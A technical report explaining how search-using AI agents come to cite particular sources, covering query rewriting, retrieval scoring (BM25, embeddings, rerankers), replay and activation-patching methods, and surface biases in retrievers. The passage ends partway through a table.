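# Explaining Why Search-Using AI Agents Select Particular Sources for Particular Queries

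## What has to be explained when a search agent picks a source?

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and uses them to answer. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek work this way when they search the web, as do "deep research" products, which spend many minutes on one report. The answer usually includes citations, which are links to pages that ought to support it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of these four chatbots. In the ChatGPT conversations, the search tool returned about 43 web addresses per question, and the answer cited about four. Research on source selection tries to explain why an agent cites some of the pages its search returns and not others.

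In this report, a document is one page or passage that a search returns, and its source is the site, publisher or seller it comes from. Researchers usually identify a source by its web domain. A newspaper, for example, is one source that may supply a hundred documents. Most people who ask why an agent favours certain sources are thinking of publishers, but every step of the process acts on documents, so a preference for a publisher must operate through its documents.

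### From a question to a citation

Suppose a parent asks whether creatine, a muscle-building supplement, is safe for a fifteen-year-old. The model may answer from what it learned in training, without searching, and so select no source. Models differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of such a gap comes from the instructions a company gives its model. When o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was given GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions, the number of prompts it searched on fell from 634 to 478. That is still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140, so most of the difference between the two comes from the models themselves.

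If the model does search, it turns the parent's question into one or more queries, a step called query rewriting. One query might be "creatine supplementation adolescents safety review", where the added word "review" shifts the search towards medical literature and away from parenting forums. In *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a research agent for climate science, the user's words never reach the search engine.

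The query goes to a retriever, which scores documents against it and returns the best matches. *CMIP-Forge* uses two scoring methods, one that matches keywords and one that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Each method supplies 50 candidates, and the system merges the two lists. A reranker, a model that processes the query and each document together, then reorders the merged list. The candidate set is all the documents that reach the agent across all its searches in one run.

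At this point the agent often sees only a title, an address and a short excerpt for each result. The agent in *OpenResearcher* (2026), an open system for generating examples of long research sessions, has three tools. "Search" returns such a list, "open" fetches a full page, and "find" locates an exact string within it. Other search tools return long stretches of page text immediately, so opening a page is hardly a separate step. Finally, the model writes its answer from the text in its context and from its training, and attaches citations.

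### Retrieved, opened, relied on, cited

When people say that an agent "used" a source, they may mean that the retriever returned one of its documents, that the agent opened the document, that the answer relied on it, or that the answer cited it. Reliance means that the document causally affected the answer, which would have been different without it. Logs can record retrieval, opening and citation, but not reliance.

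Agents often cite pages that they never opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) describes a research agent from Anthropic that had a page-fetching tool in all 18 of its runs and never called it, yet its reports contained 961 citations. Such agents can still draw on the text in the search results, so when they cite a page they didn't open, they may well have read an excerpt of it.

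An answer can also draw on a document without citing it. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked each against the pages that the search had returned. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by returned pages that the answer did not cite. This suggests that the answers relied a good deal on uncited pages, but does not prove it, because the model may have known the facts already.

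*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the document to produce the claim. If a model states a drug interaction it learned in training and then links a page that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and readers cannot tell this from the answer.

### Preference, relevance and trust

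When asked about creatine, an agent might cite a paediatric society rather than a supplement shop. This may be a matter of relevance, because the society's page answers the question better. A source preference, in the strict sense, is a tendency to choose one source over another when their documents serve the request equally well. Whether the society deserves more trust than the shop is a separate question that depends on the two organisations' records. A model's strong preference may be well founded, or it may only reflect how often a name appeared in its training data.

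Observed citations tend to mix all of this together. Amani and colleagues found that cited pages come from domains with better Tranco ranks than the search results as a whole, and took this as a preference for authority. But Tranco ranks domains by popularity. Popular sites may also have had better pages for those questions, which would explain the result without any source preference.

Separating preference from relevance requires comparing documents from different sources that meet the same requirements at the same position. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, looked for pairs of documents from a single search call that supported the same fact. An evaluator model had to find an exact supporting quotation in each document without seeing titles, domains or ranks. A human reviewer later confirmed 103 of the 113 pairs in the analysis. The documents in the other ten pairs shared a topic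 but did not both support the same claim. If an audit includes such pairs, differences in relevance will be misread as preference.

### The chance of a citation as a product

The stages suggest a way to break a citation rate into parts:

P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(opened, given retrieved) × P(cited, given opened)

Take two invented sources.

| | Retrieved | Opened, given retrieved | Cited, given opened | Cited overall |
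|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Source B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The agent cites A twice as often as B, and this lead comes entirely from retrieval. The model cites every page it opens from B but only half of those it opens from A. If B came up as often as A and nothing else changed, the agent would cite B in 40% of runs, twice A's rate. Citation counts alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model prefers A, and a developer who retrained the model to correct this apparent bias would be working on the wrong component.

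*Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) makes the general point with a two-part version of the formula, which multiplies the chance that a page is exposed to the model by the chance that it is cited once exposed. Two engines that would select the same sources from the same pages can cite very different ones if their retrieval differs, and similar citation rates can come from different combinations of the two probabilities. A laboratory test that gives the model a fixed set of documents sets exposure to 1, so it measures the model's selection but not retrieval.

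In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying the stages together gives the citation rate only if every cited document passed through every earlier stage. Otherwise, the product is too low by exactly the share of citations that skipped a stage. If "opened" is used in its narrow sense, the formula would miss about four fifths of the pages that GPT Luna 5.6 cites. The sensible fix is to count a document as opened whenever the model has read text from it, including search excerpts. The middle term is then 1 for an agent that receives an excerpt with every result, which leaves Tannenbaum's two-part version.

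B's rate of 1.0 in the second-to-last column covers only the runs in which the retriever returned B, and those may be the questions that B answers unusually well. If the retriever returned B more often, the runs would include questions that suit it less, and the rate would probably fall. The conditional rates of two sources are therefore comparable only over the same questions.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, found that rewriting and retrieval can alternate within one response, and they treat the stages as an analytical division, not a strict order in time. Suppose the agent in the example searches three times, each search has the same independent chance of returning each source, and the other two terms don't change. The chance of turning up at least once rises to 0.992 for A and 0.488 for B. The overall citation rates become 0.248 and 0.244, which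 nearly eliminates A's lead. Real rounds are not independent, because the agent writes its second query after reading the first results. For example, B may turn up only because a page from A mentions it by name. The product still holds for the run as a whole, but one can no longer change one term and assume the others stay fixed.

### One choice, many choices, and what counts as a cause

Explaining why an agent cited a particular page takes different evidence from explaining why it keeps citing the same publisher. A single choice is partly due to chance. When Selvam and Ghosh had the same model write answers again from identical transcripts, 15% of the yes-or-no decisions to cite a document changed. Mehri and colleagues calculate that a source absent from three repeated runs may still appear in up to 63% of runs over the long term, at 95% confidence. An explanation of one choice has to start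 from the queries and results recorded in that session. Explaining a pattern takes many questions and several runs of each, and the cause, such as a retriever's slight bias towards one domain, may not be visible in any single run.

Patterns in what an agent cites are correlations, and they may not show why it picked a source. In the searches that Selvam and Ghosh recorded, the agent cited documents at rank 1 in 85.1% of cases and documents at rank 5 in 42.8%. This gap is a poor guide to the effect of position, because search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped two matched documents in the result list and held everything else fixed, the higher place added 7.9 percentage points to a document's chance of being cited, and in a further check on held-out data it added nothing. The 7.9 points should not be subtracted from the raw gap, since a swap moves a document past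 a single rival and seldom from fifth place to first.

### Interventions on the input

That swap is an intervention, in which the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. The natural tool is replay, which reruns a recorded session with that change. Selvam and Ghosh rebuilt each conversation with live search off and altered the order or the wording of one document. They used software to check that nothing else had changed, then had the model rewrite only the final answer.

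Removing a document tests whether the answer relies on it, and reordering the results tests the effect of position. A relabelling test, which shows the same text under a different publisher's name, is the most direct check for a source preference. Removal can miss reliance when two documents contain the same fact, because removing just one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. Attribution methods, which assign each document a share of the responsibility for an answer, try to address this by removing documents in many combinations. Rerunning only the final answer step also misses any effect the changed document would have had on the agent's later queries.

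### Interventions inside the model

A language model computes its output in layers, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers, its activations. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into another to find which components cause a behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
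2. In the corrupted run the prompt names the Colosseum instead, and the answer shifts from Paris to Rome.
3. In the patched run the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones.

If the answer moves back towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. To measure how far it moves, researchers usually take the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next word, and subtract the score for Rome from the score for Paris. They do this in all three runs and compute

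score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With a difference of 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, so the patch restored half of the behaviour. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration.

van Dort and Heuss applied this to citing, in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their clean run contains a document that answers the question and their corrupted run an irrelevant document of the same form. They compare the logit of the bracket that opens a citation with that of the full stop that would end the sentence without one. A researcher interested in source preference would keep the passage the same and change only the publisher's name.

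*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying a component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying them in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. If a citation requires two components to work together, restoring only one won't restore the citation, but corrupting either will stop it. The paper also warns that results hold only for the kind of prompts compared. Comparing two runs that differ in relevance will reveal components that respond to relevance, but may miss those that respond to a publisher's name.

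### What an observer can see

How much of this anyone can do depends on access.

| Access | What becomes visible | What one can change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The text and its citations, over repeated questions | The question; one's own web pages |
| Search logs | Queries, returned documents and opened pages, as far as the log records them | The documents, their order and their labels, if one also controls the search results |
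| Model weights | Activations and the score of every possible next word | The activations themselves |

An agent's answers alone don't show the candidate set, and a data field that seems to list it may not. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of this kind, examined four public services in July 2026. Perplexity's "search results" field listed 1,150 pages, all of which were cited in the answers, so the field didn't show which pages the engine had passed over. In their ChatGPT captures, only 5 of 604 cited addresses appeared among the 1,481 displayed search results. Jiang and colleagues got a fuller view of ChatGPT from the data stream behind its web page, but they count references as part of the candidate pool, so cited pages are in it by definition.

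Search logs provide more information than citations alone. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool describes separate log entries for searching, opening a page and finding text within it, as well as a list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. But providers decide what goes into the logs. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that 7% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-4o search models in early 2025 pointed to pages missing from the models' logs, and they suspected that OpenAI had trimmed the logs. Developers who run the search tool themselves avoid this problem and can also record the documents that the reranker dropped.

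Activation patching requires access to the model's weights, so in practice the model must be open-weight or the researcher must work at the company that trained it. But the language model's weights contain nothing about the retriever. In the worked example, someone with full access to the model and none to the search engine could explain why the model cites B so readily, but not why A comes out ahead of B.

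## How do the agent's own search queries limit what it can pick?

An agent chooses among the documents that its queries return, so a source that no query returns has almost no chance of being cited. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) checked this by sending 651 questions about US home internet service to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano through an interface that lists the pages each search returned. They repeated this 13 times over 11 days. All 22,315 URLs that the model cited were among its search results.

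The rule seems to have some exceptions in everyday use. In the donated ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, about 5% of cited URLs did not appear in the recorded search results. They attribute these URLs to the model's memory, but gaps in the logs could also explain them.

An agent cannot retrieve some sources, whatever query it writes. In those conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results from ChatGPT's search engine but never appeared in the results from Claude's, so Claude's queries would not explain why it never cited a Reddit thread. For most sources, though, the chance of retrieval depends on both the search engine and the words the model sends to it.

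### One question, several queries

Jiang and colleagues recorded those words for ChatGPT. They took 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, from Search Arena, a public collection of conversations with search-using models, and entered each one on ChatGPT's website 20 times. OpenAI withdrew two of the four model settings before the study was complete, so the results cover only 32 questions for GPT-5.2 Instant and 30 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the table below, a round is one use of the search tool, which can send several queries at once.

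| ChatGPT setting | Queries per run | Rounds per run | Pages returned | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 1.18 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 1.06 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 3.20 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 1.04 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

GPT-5.3 Instant depends almost entirely on one query, so if that query misses a source, the model has no other chance to find it. GPT-5.4 Thinking sent eleven times as many queries and got back about four times as many pages, but cited only 40% more. The comparison is rough because the two models answered different sets of questions, but it suggests that extra queries mostly increase the number of pages competing for a fairly fixed number of citations.

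Neither GPT-5.3 nor GPT-5.5 Instant ever used the user's exact question as a search query, so typing that question into a search engine doesn't show what ChatGPT had to choose from.

When the model searches in several rounds, its later queries tend to be narrower. GPT-5.4 Thinking went beyond one round in 71.3% of runs, most often when it had to combine information from many places and seldom for simple factual lookups. Of the 4,077 queries it sent after the first round, only 13 repeated an earlier one. The share containing "site:", an operator that restricts results to one website, rose from 25.1% in the first round to 54.7% in later rounds, and the share with a phrase in quotation marks rose from 1.0% to 22.7%. If an agent researching creatine adds "site:nih.gov" to its query, the search can return only pages from that website, so the agent has picked the source before seeing any results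 from that search.

Agents also widen their searches after narrowing them. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million real search requests, describes a session that went from Napoleon's campaigns to Italy in 1796, back to a shorter and broader query, and then to the Egyptian expedition. Nearly half of the queries that dropped a constraint were immediately followed by one that added a constraint. So an agent that doesn't pick a source in one narrow search may have another chance to pick it if it keeps searching.

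Amani and colleagues found that other chatbots also split questions, with an average of 3.07 queries per question for ChatGPT, 1.80 for Claude, 4.55 for Grok and 2.63 for DeepSeek. In these products, Claude sends one query at a time, while the other three send several in parallel. But when Amani and colleagues called the models directly, Grok and DeepSeek also sent one at a time, so the difference probably comes more from the companies' instructions than from the models.

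In the same study, about 30% of the terms in first-round queries matched the user's latest message, and about 80% matched the conversation history. Two people who ask the same question at the end of different conversations may therefore get different sets of candidate sources. In later rounds, more of the terms came from earlier search results.

### The language of the query

For the Chinese questions, 67.0% of GPT-5.3 Instant runs and 69.6% of GPT-5.5 Instant runs used only English queries. The earlier GPT-5.2 Instant used both Chinese and English queries in 96.8% of its runs. An English query mostly returns English pages, so the English-only runs probably excluded many Chinese publishers before their pages could be compared with English ones on quality. Users have no reason to suspect this, because the answer they see is in Chinese.

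Choosing the right language is hard even for agents that do switch. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions that can't be answered by searching in just one language. In one, the agent has to find a town using a church and a person, but the benchmark's database names the church only in French and the person only in Serbian. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 69.7% correctly. In 65.7% of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify, the agent had not searched in all the languages it needed. Yet only 5.8% came from sticking to the user's language or falling back on English. More often, the agent switched to a wrong language or searched in only some of the right ones. Searching only in English, as ChatGPT tends to do on its quick settings, can therefore make an agent miss foreign sources, but it is perhaps not the usual reason that agents miss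 them when they search at length.

### The same question, different candidates

The model rewrites the question afresh on each run, so the candidate set changes. Chen and Koudas compared pairs of runs on the same day using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. The pages vary less than the queries, presumably because differently worded queries often reach the same page.

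Jiang and colleagues compared the candidate pages from repeated runs of the same question. Two runs had an overlap of about 0.30 for pages and 0.40 for websites, so repeated runs often bring back different pages from the same sites. With GPT-5.3 Instant, 40.8% of the pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 9.4% appeared in 14 or more. GPT-5.5 Instant found more distinct pages per question over the 20 runs, 132 compared with 96, but its candidate sets were no more stable.

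ChatGPT was also more likely to cite candidates that appeared in more runs. Jiang and colleagues set aside one run at a time, counted how often each of its candidates had appeared in the other 19, and tested whether that count separated the cited candidates from the uncited ones. They kept the runs separate because a page that appears more often has more chances to be cited, so counting appearances and citations over the same runs would have built in the result. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cited candidate has a higher count than a randomly chosen uncited one, where 0.5 is chance. With GPT-5.3 Instant, it was 0.619 for pages and 0.666 for websites. With GPT-5.5 Instant, it was 0.651 for pages and 0.709 for websites.

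This signal is real but modest, and its cause is unknown. A page that many different queries reach may simply fit the question better, or rank higher whenever it appears. The counting method may also inflate the website figures, because a site counts as cited if any of its pages is cited, and sites that come up often probably have more pages in the pool. Jiang and colleagues warn that making a page appear more often would not necessarily get it cited more. Chen and Koudas found a similar pattern within single runs, where a page that several searches returned had 10.8 times the odds of being cited, but this is also a correlation.

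### How prior knowledge becomes a retrieval effect

In Chen and Koudas's runs, GPT-5.4 nano turned each question into about four keyword-style queries and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. To find out where the brands came from, they switched off search and asked the same model which brands and websites it would recommend for each question. When the model named a brand in that test, it wrote the brand into its queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% when it did not.

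If someone asks which provider has the fastest home internet, a model that associates Google Fiber with speed may search for "Google Fiber speed 2026". The results will then be full of Google Fiber's own pages and reviews of its service. An observer who sees only the results and the citations would conclude that the search engine favours Google Fiber, but the preference came from the model, which named Google Fiber in its query. In the previous section's product of probabilities, a preference that the model held before searching affects P(retrieved), the term that people tend to attribute to the retriever.

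Among pages of the same website, how often the repeated searches returned a page explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT had cited it over 90 days, while all the measured features of the page explained 2.8%. 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to websites it had named for the same question without searching. Part of this overlap reflects how well known the websites are in general, because the websites it had named for other questions still matched 25% of citations.

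Chen and Koudas present the chain from knowledge to query to citation as a hypothesis, and none of this proves that the model's knowledge causes the citations. The brands covered by a model's knowledge are usually big ones, which have more pages about them, and a well-informed person might search for the same names.

Results from their second market give it some support. They repeated the study with 55 questions about proposal-writing software from small vendors, which the model named unprompted for only 2–16% of questions. The model added a brand that hadn't been mentioned to 3% of its queries, and instead picked up vendor names from its first round of results. The habit also isn't universal, since Gemini added a brand to only 5% of its queries in the home internet market.

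Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found no such effect when they put a wrong answer into the conversation before two open-weight agents began to search. The retrieved pages changed no more than they did when the agents were rerun without the planted answer. But that answer was usually one the model itself had given without searching, so the same belief may already have steered the comparison runs.

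For a single run, a developer can try to trace where a particular name in a query came from. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts a search log into a graph in which each query is a point. An arrow leads to it from the user's question or from the earlier search whose results supplied some of its content. If neither contains the name, the arrow starts at a point labelled "prior knowledge". A language model works out most of the arrows, and the graphs agree well with 100 that people drew by hand (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean that every arrow matched). The method can still credit the wrong origin. If a brand appears in the first results and then in the second query, the graph will show an arrow from the results, even if the agent would have added the brand anyway.

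### What training does to queries

Many search agents learn to write queries through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different queries, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring queries more likely. Which queries score well depends on the retriever. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, trained language models to rewrite questions for several retrievers, rewarding them when the right passages appeared near the top of the first ten results.

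The model learned to cut questions down to a few key terms for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. It learned to write a short encyclopaedia entry as its query for Contriever, a retriever that compares embeddings and was trained on Wikipedia passages. When asked who wrote the song "God's Plan", it wrote a paragraph naming Drake, the album and the year. The model's prior knowledge shaped the search because the query already contained its expected answer. If that answer had named the wrong songwriter, the retriever would probably have ranked documents about the wrong person higher.

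Small changes in phrasing can matter as much as names. With Contriever, the query "Can someone be both white and Latino?" scored 0.542 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, while "Being white and Latino" scored 0.965. When Yuan and colleagues compared the best queries for different retrievers, they found that the queries hardly differed in meaning but differed about ten times as much in wording. An agent that learned to phrase queries for one search engine may therefore miss good sources on another because its phrasing doesn't suit that engine.

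Training also changes how much an agent searches. In *KARL* (2026), reinforcement learning shortened the agent's search sessions. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the number of distinct queries during training. The number fell under two existing methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, but rose to more than six per question under a new method that teaches the model to recognise when it has not found enough. With the new method, the agent also found more of the relevant documents.

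Model size also affects how often an agent searches. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) logged two versions of the open agent Search-R1 given the same kind of training. On about 7,400 questions that require combining several facts, the 3-billion-parameter version searched 284 times in total, while the 7-billion-parameter version searched about 21,700 times. The smaller version answered almost everything from memory, so it had no candidate set for most questions.

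These studies all measured whether agents found the right passages or answers, not which publishers benefited. A model trained to write encyclopaedia-style queries will probably find more encyclopaedia-style sources, but this is an inference.

### Testing what a query did

Replay can also show whether a query led the agent to pick a source. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies replay to documents. It deletes one from a list of results and reruns the session from that step, so the agent's later queries can change too.

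A developer who controls the search tool and has a log of each query with its ranked results can test queries in the same way. Resending the recorded queries unchanged shows how much the search results vary when the query stays the same. Deleting a brand, a year or a site restriction from a query shows how that element affected the results. Swapping in the queries from another run shows whether the queries account for the difference between the two runs.

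Northlink is an invented internet provider. A user asks which provider has the fewest outages, and the agent sends the query "Northlink fiber outages 2026". The search returns five documents, two of them from Northlink's own site. The developer then tries some variants of the query, and each also returns five documents.

| Query sent | Documents shared with the original five | Jaccard overlap | Documents from Northlink |
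|---|---|---|---|
| Same query again | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2 |
| Year deleted | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2 |
| Brand deleted | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0 |

Deleting the year from the query changes the results no more than resending the same query does, so there is no sign that the year had any effect. Deleting the brand name changes the results much more and removes Northlink from them. Since any change of wording can alter the results, a careful developer would also replace "Northlink" with a rival's name. If the rival's site then takes the two places Northlink held, naming a provider brings its pages into the results. A proper test would average over many questions.

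Comparing candidate sets doesn't require running the model again, but it only shows what the agent could have picked. To learn the effect on citations, the developer has to let the agent continue from the changed results. The developer should also change the recorded query to match those results, because the agent may search again if it detects a mismatch.

The same swap can explain a change over time. Imagine that a model update cuts Northlink's citation rate from 34% to 16% while the search engine stays the same. The old model named Northlink in its queries in 60% of runs, and cited it in 50% of those runs and 10% of the others. The new model names it in 20% of runs, and cites it in 40% of those and 10% of the others. If the developer gives the new model the old model's queries, it should cite Northlink in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28% of runs. Mehri and colleagues give the general formula,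 which splits the change into a part due to the queries and a part that remains when the queries are held fixed:

(0.16 − 0.28) + (0.28 − 0.34) = −0.12 − 0.06 = −0.18

So 12 of the 18 points come from the new queries and 6 from how the new model treats the same results. This split depends on the direction of the swap. Giving the old model the new queries yields a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%, which attributes 16 points to the queries and 2 to the model's treatment of the results. It is best to run the swap in both directions and report the range.

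Developers who rely on a provider's built-in search usually can't replace the agent's queries with their own, and may not see all of them. Of 179 Gemini responses with search that Mehri and colleagues collected in July 2026, 108 listed no queries. In 85 of 90 ChatGPT captures, the list had a single query, and Mehri and colleagues treat such lists as a lower bound on the number of queries run. If some queries are hidden, resending the visible ones would reproduce only part of the candidate set, and a source that the visible queries don't return might have come from a hidden one.

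## Which features of a page make a retriever rank it highly?

A search tool can score documents by matching keywords, comparing embeddings or using a reranker. In their standard forms, all three work on a document's text and have no separate input for its publisher. The wording and layout of a publisher's pages therefore determine how they rank, unless the engine adds other signals, as commercial engines probably do.

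### Keyword scoring

BM25, the standard keyword formula, computes a score for each word of the query and adds them up:

score = Σ IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, and Lavg is the average document length in the collection. The constant k controls how quickly the gain from each repetition shrinks, and b controls how much greater length lowers a document's score. Common values are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

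Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents averaging 500 words each. "Creatine" occurs in 20 of them and "safety" in 2,000, so their IDF values are 6.19 and 1.61. An agent searches for "creatine safety", and the retriever ranks two hypothetical pages.

| | Words | "creatine" | "safety" | Points for "creatine" | Points for "safety" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatric society | 250 | 3 times | once | 10.9 | 2.0 | 12.9 |
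| Supplement shop | 1,000 | 6 times | 4 times | 10.1 | 2.3 | 12.4 |

For the society's page, "creatine" scores 6.19 × (3 × 2.2) / (3 + 1.2 × 0.625) = 10.9 points. The shop's page uses both words more often but scores lower because it is four times as long. Each repetition of a word also adds less than the one before. On the society's page, the first "creatine" adds 7.8 points, the next two add 3.1 together, and three more would add only 1.2.

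BM25 gives rare words the most weight, so a brand name that an agent adds to its query can dominate the score. BM25 then amplifies the query's bias toward that brand, although it has no such bias built in.

### Embeddings and rerankers

A dense retriever turns the query and each document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. It usually scores a document by the dot product of its embedding and the query's, multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products. A page about "muscle-building supplements for adolescents" can score well on "creatine teenagers" even though the two phrases share no words. The search tool computes the documents' embeddings in advance to keep searches fast, so a single embedding must represent the whole document before the query is known.

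A cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, can compare every word of the query with every word of the document. It has to run separately for each query-document pair, which is too slow for a whole collection, so search tools use it only on the best candidates from a faster method.

### What researchers have found inside rankers

Neural rankers have no hand-written formula, so researchers have to find out by experiment which features raise a page's score. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) studied a small 12-layer cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of search questions and passages. They made pairs of documents that differed in one respect, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end. In another set, the extra word was "Toronto", which is close in meaning but not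 a match.

They then used path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching shows that a component affects the output but not by which route. In path patching, the researcher copies one component's activations from the run with the extra word, lets a single later component respond to them, and freezes everything else. Lu and colleagues applied this to attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between words, and traced the score through three groups of them:

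1. Thirteen heads in the early and middle layers match query words with identical or similar words in the document. Their signal levels off as a word repeats and shifts with document length, two effects that BM25 also has.
2. Two heads in the layers after that spread information about the rarest query words across the whole query.
3. Four heads near the end collect the matches for the final score. Three of them focus on the rarer words.

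The model's embedding matrix, the table of numbers it first uses to represent each word, encodes how rare each word is. One direction in that table has a correlation of −0.71 with inverse document frequency (IDF), a measure of word rarity.

Lu and colleagues tested this account in several ways. When they replaced the output of the thirteen matching heads with its average, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. When they edited the stored rarity of "computer" to make the word count for more, a document that read "computer computer computer" scored higher on a query containing that word. They also built a linear formula from the parts they had found. Across 12 datasets, the formula's scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's own, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25. The formula leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained, and they did not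 examine the model's feed-forward layers, which process each word separately.

Dense retrievers also seem to track how often query words appear in a document. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025) repeated a 2024 experiment on TAS-B, a small dense retriever with six layers. The experiment patched activations from runs on documents with an added query word into runs without that word. The original study found four attention heads that carry information about word frequency, but its code put a filler word in the wrong place. The reproduction corrected this error and found three.

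Van Marken and Petcu then added the same word up to ten more times. The influence of the heads involved grew more and more slowly, as the BM25 formula predicts. But the extra word lowered the score in about 8% of document pairs when it had been added once before, and in 39% when it had been added ten times. They dropped these pairs before analysing the heads, so this pattern describes only the cases in which repetition helped. Documents that end in ten copies of one word are also unlike anything the model saw in training.

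Some search systems rerank documents by asking a general language model whether each one answers the query. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 100 questions, they copied activations from a run with a relevant document into a run with an irrelevant one and measured how far the answer moved from "no" to "yes". Copying had the most effect at the document's words in the early layers, at the instruction's words in the middle layers, and at the final position, where the model produces its answer, in the later layers. Qwen and Mistral models of similar size showed much the same pattern.

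Liu and colleagues tested whether the heads they had found were necessary by disabling 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. The model's F1 score at judging relevance fell from 0.91 to 0.47, about the level of guessing, while disabling 80 random heads did not change the score. They don't claim that these heads are sufficient for the task. The experiment shows where the model processes relevance, but because they swapped whole documents, it doesn't show which features of a page make the model answer "yes".

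The closest evidence on that question is correlational. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied RankLLaMA-7B, a language model fine-tuned as a reranker. Fine-tuning had changed every attention layer, but when they undid the changes in all but a few adjacent middle layers, the model kept more than half of its gain in ranking quality. The layers where fine-tuning helped more also tended to be those where attention to rare words had grown more (rank correlation 0.92). *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) also finds the most useful heads for reranking in the middle layers.

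Commercial rankers quite likely reward matches on rare words too, since very different models learn to do so and it is useful for ranking. The specific heads won't carry over, because each model has its own. These experiments also don't show whether commercial engines add signals from outside the text, such as links, clicks or a site's reputation, because none of the models studied had such inputs.

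### Four surface biases

Matching words and meanings is a reasonable way to find relevant pages, but it can also reward features unrelated to whether a page answers the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* by building pairs of documents that both contained the answer but differed in one surface feature. They built the pairs from Wikipedia articles in which human annotators had marked each fact and the sentence that states it.

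| Bias | Question | Document that scores higher | Document that scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | What series is "Lost Verizon" part of? | One sentence with the answer | The same sentence, followed by a plot summary |
| Literal match | When was Seyhun born? | Spells the name "Seyhun" | Spells it "Houshang Seyhoun" |
| Position | Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of? | Gives the answer at the start | Gives the answer at the end |
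| Repetition | Where was James Paul Maher born? | Repeats Maher's name in later sentences | Doesn't repeat the name |

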